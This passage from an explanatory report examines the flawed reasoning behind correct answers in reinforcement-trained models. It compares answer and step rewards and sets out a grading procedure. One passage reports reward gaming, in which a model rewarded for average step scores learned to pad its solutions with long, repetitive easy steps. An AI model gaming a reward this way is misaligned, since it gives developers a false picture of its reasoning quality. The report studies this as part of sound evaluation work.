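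The human labels show a smaller change in the false-positive rate. Annotators found flaws in 38% of right-answer solutions from the model trained on answers and 33% (153 of 457) from the other model, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of sound right answers rose from 251 to 304. The kinds of flaw changed more, by Gemini's count. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in these minor errors to longer written working, which leaves more room for them.

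Gemini wrote the marking schemes, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so its errors matter. Measured against the annotators' judgments, it missed 3% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of sound ones. Of its 388 flags, 93 (24%) were false, although Mang and colleagues say it raised very few false flags.

Over 1,024 attempts, even a low miss rate can inflate the verified score, since one wrongly accepted solution is enough. But Gemini missed 8 flawed solutions from the model trained on answers and only 1 from the other model, so its misses are unlikely to explain the gain. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the marking schemes and how much from Gemini's knowledge. Separating the two would require a comparison with Gemini scoring solutions directly, which Mang and colleagues considered too expensive.

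### When step rewards don't help

Adding step scores to the reward can make a model worse. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) averaged a process reward model's scores over the steps of each solution and added the result to the answer reward. They also tried using the scores only to choose which solutions to train on, keeping those with right answers and high step scores. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, with the better of two filtering methods in the last column.

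| Model | Answer reward only | Step scores added | Step scores as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

When the reward included step scores, the 7B model learned to write long, repetitive solutions whose many easy steps raised the average. Filtering avoided this but reduced flawed reasoning only modestly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found a flaw in 8% of solutions with correct answers after training on answers alone, and in 6% after training with the filter.

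*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reported mixed results with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. The step reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that ran much too long.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid traces, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 53.8% | 18 |
| 10% steps, 90% answers | 49.3% | Not reported |
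| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 27 |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |

Rewarding only steps produced the most correct answers but the fewest valid traces, although the paper's abstract says this reward improved reasoning. The model trained this way wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. Mixing in a small share of answer reward appears to have fixed much of this, but accuracy was lower when a small share of step reward was added to answer reward than when only answers were rewarded. The validity figures are rough because they come from only 45 traces per condition.

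Both studies rewarded models for the average quality of their steps, which a model can raise without building a better argument. Step scores may be even less useful for long traces, where most wrong steps don't affect the answer. Lee and colleagues expect step scores alone to do poorly at choosing the best of several such traces.

### A procedure for grading

Checking the final answer is enough when users need only the answer, the answer is hard to guess, the reference answers are reliable, and a recent sample of similar traces contained few flawed ones. Someone should read the steps if pupils will learn from them, developers will train models on them, or the task has no short answer. Someone should also read the steps of agent runs, because those steps can do harm even when the outcome is right.

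The following procedure measures how often right answers rest on flawed steps:

1. Write the error rule before anyone starts reading. It should cover missing justifications, mistakes that the model later corrects, and steps that inherit an error.
2. Check all the final answers with a program, and correct faulty reference answers. Yeadon and colleagues found 16 among the 99 physics questions they reviewed.
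3. Draw a random sample of right-answer traces. With 200 traces, the margin of sampling error is about six percentage points if 30% are flawed and a little over two if 3% are. Add some wrong-answer traces so that raters can't assume every answer is right.
4. Have two people read each trace independently without the reference answer. If they disagree on the verdict, bring in a third. If the exact step matters, use three from the start and expect to need more.
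5. Show the raters the reference answer only after they have recorded a verdict, and keep both the first verdict and any revision.
6. Mix in traces whose flaws are already known, and use them to estimate how often raters miss errors and raise false alarms. Then correct the flagged share for both.

Annotators for *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), which studies questions that need several pieces of evidence, followed a similar order. They first judged the steps without seeing the submitted answer, then judged whether the reasoning led to that answer, and only then compared the answer with the reference. In mathematics, the last line of the trace usually has to be hidden too, because it states the answer.

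Results from model raters support this order. When Yeadon and colleagues revealed the reference answer after a first verdict, the models located 41.8% of first errors, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start and 26.1% when they never saw it. But the models also withdrew some correct error flags on solutions with right final answers, so the first verdict is worth keeping.

For each trace, the record should include:

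- whether the final answer is right
- each rater's verdict before any discussion
- the first wrong step and the reason it is wrong
- whether the answer survives when someone corrects the error
- for an agent, any harm done and whether anyone can undo it

The published result should give the rule for what counts as an error, the number of traces, and the error rate both when one rater's objection is enough and when both raters must object.

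Reading 200 traces twice would take about seven hours for primary-school solutions, at a minute per reading, but 600 hours for olympiad proofs, at 90 minutes per reading. For proofs, a checker can do the first reading. People should then read the traces it flags and a random sample of those it passes, because otherwise the errors it misses would go uncounted.
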